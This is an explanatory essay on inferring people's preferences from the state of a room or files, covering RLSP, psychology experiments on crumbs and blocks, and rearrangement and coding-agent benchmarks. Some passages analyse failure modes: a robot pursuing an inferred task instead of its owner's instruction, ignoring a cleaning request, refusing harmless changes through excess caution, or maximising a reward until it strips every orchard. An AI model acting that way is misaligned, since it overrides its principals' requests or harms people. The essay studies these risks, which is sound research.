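Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues tested this instruction on a simulated human body in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025). They picked 50 stable poses by hand and tested whether a single model could reach each one without further training. It succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and a larger version 66 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for policies trained separately on each pose. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the same kind of goal reaching to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

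The model also has a prior about how people move, which comes from about 29 hours of motion recordings. Human judges found its movements more natural than those of the separately trained policies for 69 per cent of the poses, and less natural for 6 per cent. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that it struggled with movements unlike those in the recordings, such as movements on the ground.

These models are much more capable than Deep RLSP's cheetah, but they solve an easier problem. They are designed to treat the observed state as the goal, which is harmless when a designer has chosen a pose that the body can hold. But a robot that treated Alice's two apples as the goal would have no reason to pick a third.

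### A past in which nothing happened

Deep RLSP drops the information about where the person started. Its backward simulations may end in any state the inverse models produce, including states where nobody could have started. Chandra and colleagues list this as one difference from their own method, which includes a prior over starting states. They also report how uncertain the inferred goal is, whereas Deep RLSP looks for the weights that fit best.

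How strongly an observed state indicates a person's preferences can depend mostly on the starting state. Lindner and colleagues use the example of a house of cards. Suppose a person who wants one builds it with probability 0.5 and an indifferent person with probability 0.001. If the cards began in their box, a finished house is 500 times as likely if the person wants it as if they are indifferent. Now suppose the cards were equally likely to have started in the box or as a finished house, and that a person who wants the house always leaves it standing, while an indifferent person knocks it down half the time. The ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

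Lindner and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, the algorithm could settle on a past in which the person did nothing. If the backward path is the observed state repeated T times, and the current policy also stays still, the two feature totals are equal. The gradient is then zero, so the algorithm stops without learning why the state looks as it does.

Gravity makes the balancing cheetah an easier case. A body that does nothing falls over, so inaction can't explain the pose under an accurate inverse dynamics model. In almost any room, though, inaction could explain the state, because objects like a vase on a table stay where they are without effort.

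The inverse models also limit how far back the simulation can go. Early in training, the policy has never balanced on one leg, so an inverse policy trained on its movements cannot usefully predict how such a state arises. Lindner and colleagues therefore began with a short horizon and lengthened it during training, up to ten steps. A horizon of 30 steps gave worse results, and a likely cause is that errors build up from step to step. If each backward step were right 95 per cent of the time, ten in a row would be right 60 per cent of the time and 30 in a row only 21 per cent.

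Even a reward that fits those few steps can fail elsewhere. When Lindner and colleagues optimised the learned reward more strongly, the cheetah fell or flipped over. The algorithm had matched the features only along short paths near the observed state, and a stronger optimiser can find high rewards far from those paths.

### From a simulated body to a room

For the standard cheetah, ten steps last half a second. Alice may have lived in her house for ten years, and the evidence about her preferences comes from decisions made throughout that time. The cheetah's policy also had a single goal, while the state of a room results from many errands and interruptions.

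The "human" and the "robot" in the experiments had the same kind of body, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, so the robot could use the inferred policy directly. A robot on wheels can't copy the way Alice climbs a ladder to pick apples, so it has to learn the reward behind her movements. The cheetah tests mainly measured whether the robot moved correctly, rather than whether it had learned the reward.

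They also think their simple way of learning features and inverse models is unlikely to work in much larger environments or on real robots, although they expect progress in learned models of the world to help. People could supply some of the missing features. Ngui and colleagues learn features from the changes people make to a scene, which let people express preferences about objects and their arrangement that they can't express by moving the robot.

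The simulator may be the hardest part to replace. Deep RLSP learned how actions change the world from recordings of random movement in simulation, where the cheetah could fall without doing any damage. A robot that learned the same way in Alice's house would have to break some of her vases to learn how vases break.

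## How people and AI models infer goals from a still scene

A person who walks into Alice's house already knows how vases break, and can also infer a lot at a glance from what is there. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a house of cards. Anyone who sees it will immediately move more carefully. They argue that neither past experience nor evolution explains this caution, since most visitors have never seen a giant house of cards and our ancestors certainly hadn't. They think the visitor reasons that someone must have put a lot of effort into the cards and wouldn't have done so without caring about the result.

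People probably rely on experience more than this suggests. The visitor has handled cards before and knows that they come in a box, fall over easily and don't stack themselves. As the earlier example showed, a finished house of cards is much stronger evidence that someone wanted it if we know that the cards started in their box. RLSP gets such facts from its designer, while a visitor already knows them and has a rough idea of what people like and find tiresome.

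### Crumbs on the floor

Psychologists have tested this kind of reasoning in rooms almost as simple as RLSP's. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 participants in the United States plans of 23 rooms, each a seven-by-seven grid of squares. Each room had a possible goal in three of its corners, up to three doors, and a small pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped while walking through. Participants used sliders to rate how likely it was that the person had been heading for each corner and had come in by each door.

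The researchers' model of these judgements has nearly the same form as RLSP's likelihood. It adds up every path the person might have taken:

p(scene | door, goal) = Σ p(path | door, goal) × p(scene | path)

The first factor assumes a Boltzmann-rational walker who loses one unit of reward for each step. The second assumes that the crumbs were equally likely to fall anywhere on the path, so its value is 1 divided by the path's length if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there is one door, and everyone heading for corner A or corner C crosses the spot where the crumbs lie. If the walk to A takes 6 steps and the walk to C takes 12, crumbs are twice as likely to land on that spot when the walker is heading for A as when the walker is heading for C.

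The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' average ratings. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had fixed the model's settings before collecting the data. A rival model that used only the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and corners reached 0.49, even though they had trained it on the participants' answers.

Participants were also unsure in the same rooms as the model. Where the crumbs fitted all three corners about equally well, the average ratings were nearly even, though they would also have been even if each participant had been confident about a different corner. In a second experiment, another 40 participants each had to draw the one path they thought the person had taken. The spread of these paths directly measures the ambiguity that remains after people have applied everything they know. The share of paths ending at each corner or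 starting at each door had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's ratings, so the second group disagreed most where the first had been unsure.

The participants drew inefficient paths more often than the model did, so people seem to expect a little more wandering. The model's walker is very reliable. Its β is about 6.7, which makes it nearly 800 times less likely to choose an option worth one unit less. Alice, with β = 1, is 2.7 times less likely to choose such an option.

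Participants also found it harder to judge how many people had been in the room. When 40 participants judged whether one person or two had left two piles of crumbs, the correlation between their judgments and the model's fell to 0.76 (confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). The model and the participants differed most in rooms where one answer was only somewhat more likely than the other. A robot that has to work out whether Alice lives alone faces a similar problem.

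These correlations show how people reason but not how often they are right, because nobody had actually walked through the rooms. The instructions also removed much of the usual ambiguity by telling participants that someone had been there and had gone straight to one of three corners. Lopez-Brau and colleagues give a richer example that their model can't handle: a receptionist's empty desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a phone. Most people would conclude that the receptionist was restless, had little to do and would be back soon. To reach the same conclusion, the model would have to include the facts that anxious people chew pencils and that people rarely leave their phones behind for long.

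### Interrupted halfway

Lopez-Brau and colleagues' method simulates walks from the doors and discards those that miss the crumbs. It used more than 300,000 walks per goal, according to Chandra and colleagues, who borrowed a faster method from computer graphics. A program that draws a lit room traces rays of light backwards from the camera, because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. For the same reason, Chandra and colleagues' algorithm traces possible pasts backwards from the observed state. It then simulates a possible future from that state to each goal, so every path it samples passes through the observed state.

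They report that ten samples per goal are enough for results comparable to those of the older method. The new method's advantage depends on the task. They measured error on a scale from 0, for identical sets of probabilities, to 1, for sets that don't overlap at all. With ten samples each, the old method had an error of 0.06 in a room with two doors and the new one 0.03, so both were accurate enough. In a harder task with lettered blocks, the old method's error was 0.99 and the new one's was 0.36, which is much better but still a substantial error.

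The block task is the closest of these to a real room. Someone is stacking six blocks to spell a word when a fire alarm goes off. Participants look at the stacks left behind and judge which word she was spelling and which blocks she had touched. The robot also needs to make the second judgement, since an object that Alice never handled reveals little about what she wants. Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 participants for each experiment and found strong correlations between the model's judgements and people's, both in the block task and in two grid worlds. In one of the grid worlds, people who saw someone standing beside a key concluded that she wanted the gem behind the matching door.

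The experiment left out some positions where the person would have had no reason to be, because these scenes confused participants about the task. The close match therefore holds for scenes that make sense under some goal. Many scenes in real rooms don't, and RLSP had similar trouble with the battery inserted at the 98th step.

People also have to judge what a missing trace means. *What happened here?* found that children readily reconstruct someone's actions from indirect evidence, and it also examines how they reason when there is none. If someone lifts an upside-down cup full of rice, some grains will probably spill, but lifting a cup with a few large stones under it may leave no trace. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody lifted the cup of rice, but it provides almost no evidence about whether someone lifted the cup of stones.

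### What most people want and what this person wants

AI models trained on human text and images have learned much of the general knowledge that people use to interpret a room. They could supply RLSP with facts that its designer would otherwise have to write down, such as that dust settles by itself and that scrubbing a carpet is hard work. They could also supply a prior over preferences, because they can predict fairly well what most people want.

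An observer can have relevant knowledge and still fail to apply it to a scene. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for different predators, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite research in which the monkeys failed to infer from a python's fresh tracks that a python was nearby. An AI model might also fail in the opposite way, by giving a sensible answer from general knowledge without using the scene.

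Suppose 60 per cent of people keep their pans in a cabinet and 40 per cent keep them in a drawer. A robot that always guesses "cabinet" will be right in 60 per cent of homes. Now suppose people put each pan in its usual place nine times out of ten, and the robot sees one pan in Alice's drawer. That pan favours the drawer as her usual place by 9 to 1, or 6 to 1 once we include the 60/40 prior. The prior, which describes people in general, affects how confident the robot should be, but only the pan is evidence about Alice in particular.

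Some tests of personalisation don't separate an individual's preferences from what is typical. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adapts Housekeep, a dataset in which people often disagreed about where an object could go. It turns their answers into a single "user" by taking the most frequent place for each object, so a model could do well on such a test by predicting the typical places.

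Assuming typical tastes would most harm people with unusual habits. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes someone who keeps belongings in view because they are likely to forget anything out of sight. A model that assumed typical tastes would treat those belongings as clutter and put them all away.

### Tidying partly filled shelves

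The clearest numbers come from PARSEC, a benchmark that *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* introduced. For the benchmark, 72 users each arranged six sets of household objects in one environment, such as a pantry or a fridge. Researchers then removed objects from one arrangement, and each method had to put them back where the user had placed them. Some methods were trained on other users' arrangements, and the table shows results for types of furniture missing from that training data. Collin and Ayub added the last two methods in the table.

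| Method | Evidence about this user | Uses a language model | Objects placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSOR | Current shelves | No | 31% |
| TidyBot-Random | One earlier arrangement | Yes | 44% |
| ContextSortLM | Five earlier arrangements and current shelves | Yes | 59% |
| PEM | Five earlier arrangements and current shelves | No | 59% |
| APOLLO | Five earlier arrangements and current shelves | Only when unsure | 61% |

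ConSOR comes closest to inference from a single observed state. Its average is low partly because some tests began with empty shelves, which gave no evidence about the user. On crowded shelves, it did about as well as TidyBot-Random.

PEM is a small network that Collin and Ayub trained from scratch on a few of one user's earlier arrangements, so it has no information about what other people do. In this test, it still matched ContextSortLM, which combined the same examples with the general knowledge of a 2023 version of GPT-4. A current language model might do better.

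A perfect score may be impossible, because users often put the same kind of object in different places. If someone uses two identical shelves interchangeably, no method can name the right one more than half the time. The benchmark's creators also asked 108 people to compare the predictions of four methods with the user's earlier arrangements. Raters judged that no prediction fully matched the user's preferences in 27 per cent of responses for grids of identical shelves, compared with 4 per cent for furniture with several kinds of surface. Some who gave this answer wrote that the user's preferences were unclear. Part of the error therefore seems to come from the evidence rather than the methods.

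The methods in the table take lists of objects and shelves as input instead of photographs. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* describes a few methods that work from images, including one that uses a vision-language model but only arranges tabletops. There is little evidence about whole photographed rooms. Ying and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that accepts video, was worse than people at inferring goals, but they used animations, which, unlike still scenes, show how things move.

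### Existing files as evidence

Researchers can run a more controlled test with software agents, because files are easier to change than houses. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents, built on Claude and GPT models, to add a feature to a small program. The researchers chose six details that programmers can write in two equally good ways, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text.

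With no examples to follow, the agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs, which shows their prior. When all the existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs, so they clearly used the scene. But they had instructions to follow the existing conventions, so the result doesn't show that they would treat old code as evidence of what its owner wants. The owner may have written it that way to meet a requirement that no longer applies.

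The position of the examples also affected the agents' choices. They adopted the unusual style 96 per cent of the time when three files in the part of the program being extended used it, but only 4 per cent of the time when the three files were in a neighbouring part. In one case, moving a single example to another file raised adoption from 0 to 11 runs out of 15. This may be reasonable if that file does a similar job to the new one, but it means we can't predict the agents' choices by counting examples.

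*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes checking for counterexamples before treating a pattern as a convention. In Jinja, a tool for generating text from templates, several functions return a special "undefined" value when given empty input, but others that take the same kind of input don't. An agent that looked only at the functions that return "undefined" would infer a rule the programmers never followed.

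Inferring goals from personal files is harder. In *FileGram* (2026), systems had to learn a user's habits from records of how the user read, created and reorganised files, and existing memory systems reached at most about 50 per cent accuracy. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents that must infer some details from a user's history and ask about others. The best score for completing actions was 91.6 per cent, but no agent fully succeeded at more than 47.7 per cent of tasks. Both tests supply a history instead of one snapshot. According to *MyPCBench* (2026), earlier tests of computer-use agents mostly ran on empty desktops. Real computers often keep some of the past. *HippoCamp* (2026) notes that version histories and folder structures reflect how their owner meant to organise things, and a version history is in effect part of the trajectory.

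### Testing whether a model used the scene

Zhu and colleagues' design would also work for a photographed kitchen. Researchers could first measure a model's prior by showing it an empty kitchen and asking where the cups should go. They could then show it the same kitchen with ten cups on the open shelf, and again with ten cups in the cabinet. Suppose the model gives the cabinet a probability of 90 per cent for the empty kitchen and 85 per cent when all the cups are on the shelf. Its odds for the cabinet have then fallen only from 9 to 1 to 5.7 to 1, which is much too little if the owner placed each cup separately.

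Researchers could run a similar test on PARSEC without new photographs by replacing a user's arrangements with those of someone else who had the same furniture. If a method's accuracy stayed the same, the method wasn't using what was particular to that user. Collin and Ayub ran a milder test on a second benchmark, in which a language model simulated 30 users. When they misplaced two of the ten objects on view, ContextSortLM's accuracy fell from 24.3 to 22.9 per cent, while APOLLO's fell by 0.5 percentage points and PEM's by 0.1. Collin and Ayub conclude that APOLLO and PEM are relatively stable, but a method that made little use of the current scene would also be stable.

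A model could pass these tests by copying whatever arrangement it sees. To find out whether it infers a preference, researchers should keep the photograph but change the story behind it. They could tell the model that movers put the cups on the shelf this morning and that the owner hasn't been home since. The cups' position is then no longer evidence of what the owner wants, so the model's answer should return to about 90 per cent for the cabinet.

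People should answer the same questions as the model, using sliders like those in the crumb experiments. If they are unsure where Alice wants her cups and the model is certain, the model is probably relying on what most people want.

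## Acting on the inferred preferences: when they favour doing nothing or say nothing

A robot that simply maximises the reward it has inferred for Alice would do nothing in many rooms of her house. The RLSP algorithm assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward when she arrived at the observed state, so the reward it infers will very probably rank that state at or near the top. A robot that starts there will usually stand still if it can. Shah and colleagues met this problem when they planned their tests of RLSP, so they gave the robot separate instructions in every room but the apple room to make the tests informative.

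Shah calls this tendency a "status quo bias" in the dissertation. The phrase comes from research on human decisions, such as *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, where it describes people who stick with what they have. The robot's bias follows from its assumptions about Alice. If she were perfectly rational and had picked the observed state from all possible states, as in the simplified likelihood of Jeon and colleagues, no other state could have a higher reward. If she is Boltzmann-rational, other states could have a higher reward, but they strongly tend not to.

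The bias is strongest for features that are already at a limit. The number of broken vases can't fall below zero, so if broken vases have a negative weight, a room without any can't be improved in that respect. The number of apples in a basket can still rise, so if apples have a positive weight, the robot picks more.

### Why leaving things alone is often right

Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that if people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, most ways of changing it will make it worse, so doing nothing will often be one of the better options. Shah also argues that to do better than Alice did, a robot has to know where she went wrong, which requires a model of her mistakes. Without one, it can at best match her, which mostly means leaving the house as it is.

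The Boltzmann formula already models some mistakes. If Alice values the vase at 2, she still breaks it about one time in eight, and a robot that maximises her reward can avoid these random slips. But the robot can't correct a mistake she makes every time. If she overwaters her cactus every day, the robot will conclude that she likes the soil wet and will keep it that way.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a better model of mistakes is hard to learn from behaviour alone, but mistakes that fade with practice may be easier to handle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's reward and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. This observer sees the learning happen, whereas a snapshot of Alice's house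 mixes things she arranged in her first week with things she arranged ten years later.

### Conservative and vacuous inferences

An inference is conservative if the inferred reward ranks the observed state at or near the top. It is vacuous if the posterior equals the prior, meaning the robot learned nothing from the state. In either case, a robot without instructions may do nothing. If the robot has instructions, a conservative inference gives it a reason to avoid changing the state, while a vacuous one adds no reason to avoid disturbing things the instructions don't mention.

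| What the robot finds or assumes | What kind of inference results |
|---|---|
| A fragile thing survived many chances to break it | Conservative, and usually correct |
| A person left something alone, and the robot ignores the effort of changing it | Conservative, and often wrong |
| A vase is whole, and the assumed past is too long | Conservative, and too strong |
| The features can single out the observed state | Conservative, whatever the state is |
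| Nobody could have changed the thing | Vacuous |
| The person had no reason to go near it | Nearly vacuous |
| The assumed past is very short and the starting state unknown | Vacuous or nearly so |
| The robot assumes that the person acts at random (β = 0) | Vacuous |

A single set of weights can hide that an inference is vacuous. Suppose Alice has twenty steel ornaments, has decided about each one separately, and has left ten of them standing. The best estimate of how much she values a standing ornament is zero, and so is the estimate for a vase sealed behind a wall. With a standard normal prior, though, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.4 for the ornaments and still 1 for the vase. The robot has good evidence that Alice is nearly indifferent to whether the ornaments stand, and no evidence about the vase. RLSP outputs a zero in both cases, so its robot treats them alike.

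### Adding the instructions

People rarely ask a robot to keep things as they are. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as ways in which we want our house to differ from how it is now. If Alice has a messy room, the inferred reward won't favour cleaning it, even if her instructions do. Shah and colleagues combine the two by adding them:

final weights = inferred weights + λ × specified weights

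The number λ determines how much the instructions count. The earlier example of the vase on a two-unit shortcut used λ = 1. When there had been ten chances to break the vase, the robot with the narrow prior valued it at 1.63 and broke it, while the robot with the wide prior valued it at 3.28 and went around it.

A different λ could reverse either decision. The first robot would spare the vase if λ were below about 0.8, and the second would break it if λ were above 1.64. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they tested. They could do this because they had written the true reward for each room, but nobody has the true reward for a real house.

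"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" also tests using the instructions as the robot's first guess about Alice. The prior is a bell curve centred on the specified weights, and the weights RLSP infers become the final reward. For the vase, this makes no difference when λ = 1, because the instructions don't mention vases and both priors therefore centre the vase's weight on zero.

The two rules can give different results even for things that the instructions mention. Suppose Bob asks the robot to clean his carpet, which puts a weight of −2 on the stain, and the stain is still there after ten chances to remove it. If the robot ignores effort, it infers a value of +1.63 for the stain. Under the additive rule, the final weight is −0.37, so the robot still has a slight reason to clean. Under the other rule, with a prior centred on −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the final weight is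 +0.90, so the robot leaves the stain alone despite Bob's request.

If the robot knows that cleaning would have taken Bob five units of effort, the final weights are −1.94 and −1.66, and it cleans under both rules. At least some conflicts between the preferences inferred from a room and its owner's instructions therefore come from a poor model of the past, which no combining rule will fix.

Shah and colleagues regard both rules as simple heuristics. Centring the prior on the instructions assumes that Alice's reward is probably close to the one she gave the robot, so it is a heuristic even though it looks like proper Bayesian reasoning. She probably gave the instructions because she wants to change a state she has already arranged, so the two rewards should differ in predictable ways. Yet if the prior puts little probability on the specified weights, the robot may have no reason to do what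 she asked.

They compared the two rules in the vase, train and battery rooms by varying the standard deviation of the prior and measuring how much true reward the robot earned. An exact planner often behaved identically under both rules, so they also used planners that make some random choices. The rules performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding the rewards is slightly more robust. Adding them also works when the two rewards use different features.

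RLSP can also infer tasks that conflict with instructions. It infers tasks for the robot in the apple and battery rooms, and Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, because the robot may carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

### Separating errands from standing conditions

One proposed remedy is to split the inferred reward into the task Alice was carrying out and the conditions she wants to stay true throughout. These conditions are called "frame conditions", after the frame problem in AI, where a description of a change must also specify everything that stays the same. The robot would keep the frame conditions but replace Alice's task with the instructions it has been given.

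Suppose the inferred weights are 1.5 for the black door, where Alice was heading, and −3 for each broken vase, while the instructed weight is 1 for the purple door. A robot that adds all these weights together will avoid the vase but go to the black door instead of the purple one. If it leaves out the weight on the black door, it will go to the purple door and still avoid the vase.

The split is hard to make. The robot could look for preferences that several people share, as in the house with two people, or for those that one person keeps while her tasks change, as Shah and Krasheninnikov also suggest. Both require more variety than a single errand provides. Some preferences also fit both categories. Keeping the toy train running requires a trip with a battery every ten steps, but Alice may think of a running train as part of how the house should be. A robot that classes keeping the train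 running as one of her errands will let it stop.

### Planning for what the robot doesn't know

A robot could also keep the whole posterior over reward weights. The sampling version of RLSP proposes a small random change to the current weights and works out how a person with the new weights would behave. If the new weights are more probable given the observed state, it accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new weights' posterior probability divided by that of the current weights. The method is slow because each proposal requires a new planning calculation. Shah and colleagues averaged the samples, but suggested that future work could use the full set to plan cautiously.

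*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tests two simple forms of cautious planning in grid worlds. The planner scores each state either by its lowest reward across the sampled weights or by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance. Both forms build on inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats a designer's written reward as evidence about the intended one.

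Suppose the robot can save two units by taking a shortcut that breaks the sealed vase, and its belief about the vase's value is a standard normal distribution. The vase's expected value is zero, so an ordinary planner breaks it. A cautious planner draws samples from the belief and plans for the worst one. With 100 samples, the worst loss is typically about 2.5, so the robot takes the detour. With only ten, it is typically about 1.5, so the robot breaks the vase. How careful the robot is can therefore depend on the number of samples.

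Cautious planning also needs a baseline. If the feature counts broken vases, breaking one adds an uncertain amount to the reward, so the cautious robot leaves it whole. If the feature counts intact vases, each whole vase adds an uncertain amount, so the robot can make its reward more certain by smashing it. Liampas mentions the possibility of comparing each state with a set of baseline features. The observed state is a natural choice of baseline and removes this problem.

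With that baseline, a cautious robot that has learned nothing behaves much like one penalized for changing things. It leaves the sealed vase intact, but it may also refuse to throw out the old newspapers beside it. Liampas observed "blindness to success" in this kind of planning, presumably because a robot that focuses on the worst outcomes passes over good ones.

The right amount of caution also depends on whether someone can intervene. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that a system acting on its own must be more risk-averse than one that gives advice, because nobody is there to reject its bad decisions. If a robot shows Alice its route before setting off, more mistakes about the vase are acceptable because she can reject the route.

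### Updating the first belief

In Shah's dissertation, the robot forms an initial belief about the person's preferences from the observed state, then revises it as they interact. In this setting, called an assistance game, the robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows, so studying the room is useful from the start. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the assistant and the user act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about.

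The assistant keeps revising its estimate of the user's preferences, which should weaken the status quo bias. But Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues note that assistance games are hard to scale up, because the assistant needs an accurate model of the user and has to plan under uncertainty. A robot in Alice's house already needs an accurate model of her to interpret her room, so errors in that model could affect both its initial belief about her preferences and its later revisions.

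*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler version that repeats over many rounds. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms for this version with proven guarantees on how far the person and robot fall short of the best joint policies in hindsight. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but they are all fixed before play begins, so the guarantees probably don't cover someone whose tastes change in response to what the robot does.

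Jeon and colleagues combine the room with later evidence by multiplying the likelihoods, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent once we know the reward. Suppose the vase has survived three chances, which favours caring (v = 2) over indifference by 5.5 to 1. The robot then asks Alice whether she would rather have it break the vase or take a detour that costs her two units. If she answers with β = 1, she chooses the detour 50 per cent of the time if she cares and 12 per cent if she is indifferent. Choosing the detour therefore favours caring by 4.2 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence together favour it by 23 to 1.

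Asking only whether she would prefer the vase whole or broken would be less useful. Someone who is indifferent says "whole" half the time, so that answer can favour the hypothesis that she cares by at most 2 to 1. The assumption that the state and the answers are independent evidence can also fail. If Bob has got used to his mess, his room and his answers will both mislead us about his preferences in the same direction, and multiplying the likelihoods will count that error twice.

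### When to ask

Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot ask people about features whose weights are uncertain, and about those whose weights are certain but conflict with the instructions. Asking takes people's time, so the robot needs to estimate what an answer is worth.

For the sealed vase on the two-unit shortcut, an answer helps only if Alice values the vase at more than two units, since the robot would otherwise break it anyway. With a prior standard deviation of 1, this is so unlikely that even a perfectly reliable answer is worth less than 0.01 units on average. With a standard deviation of 3, it is worth 0.45. If a question takes up time worth 0.1 units to Alice, a robot with the narrower prior will break her vase without asking, and one with the wider prior will ask. The designer therefore still has to choose a prior when the robot can ask questions, and the choice matters most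 when the robot has learned nothing from the state.

Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the kind of feedback expected to be most informative for the effort it requires. In their experiments, demonstrations were best while the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons between two options were better later. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose which situations to ask about as well as how to ask. The robot groups similar situations, asks more often in groups where its predictions have been wrong, and turns the answers into a penalty for side effects.

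One of their four tests is a room with vases, where breaking one on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on a carpet. Corrections reduced the damage with the least feedback, but somebody had to supervise the robot constantly. Overall, their method matched or beat the alternatives at avoiding side effects. They say this didn't substantially affect the task, but in the vase room the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 63. It was 54 for a robot that knew the true penalties, so most of the increase came from avoiding damage and the rest from imperfect learning or chance.

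Anand and Saisubramanian simulated the answers in the vase room, and their method assumes that people's feedback is accurate. Their robot began by assuming that all its actions were harmless. The observed state could give it a better starting point. An intact vase in a busy hallway gives the robot some reason to go around it, so it could ask about the attic instead.

More kinds of feedback don't always produce a better reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and averaged the rewards learned from each. For a simulated cheetah, the averaged reward did as well as the best single kind. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes did worse. Averaging rewards resembles the additive rule for instructions because neither accounts for how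 much evidence supports each weight. Giving less influence to more uncertain rewards still helped the walker only a little.

### Penalties on change as a safety measure

A penalty on change protects things that Alice never went near, which RLSP can't do, but it also blocks changes she would welcome. RLSP passed five of the six tests by Shah and colleagues, counting the two battery variants separately. Relative reachability passed three and the deviation penalty two, and each also passed the easy battery variant if the penalty was small. These totals are weak evidence of which approach is safer, because Shah and colleagues designed the rooms to show the properties of RLSP. Shah expects that RLSP would probably fail in the environments that Krakovna and colleagues built for relative reachability, since nobody has been acting in them.

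Shah doubts that any size of penalty would be satisfactory. A small one might not prevent a catastrophe, a large one might stop the robot from doing what people want, and one in between might have both problems. Inferring preferences instead helps with the second problem, but it gives up a protection that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's values. A designer could combine inference with a penalty, for example by penalising only changes to things the robot has learned little about.

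Shah presents RLSP as a way to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about what people want without asking more of them, not as a replacement for these penalties or a way to prevent catastrophe. Shah sees inferred preferences as a possible part of systems that follow ordinary human norms, and warns against using them as a goal to maximise. Maximising even a correct positive weight on apples would be dangerous. The weighted sum keeps rising as Alice gets more apples, so a sufficiently capable robot would strip every orchard it could reach.
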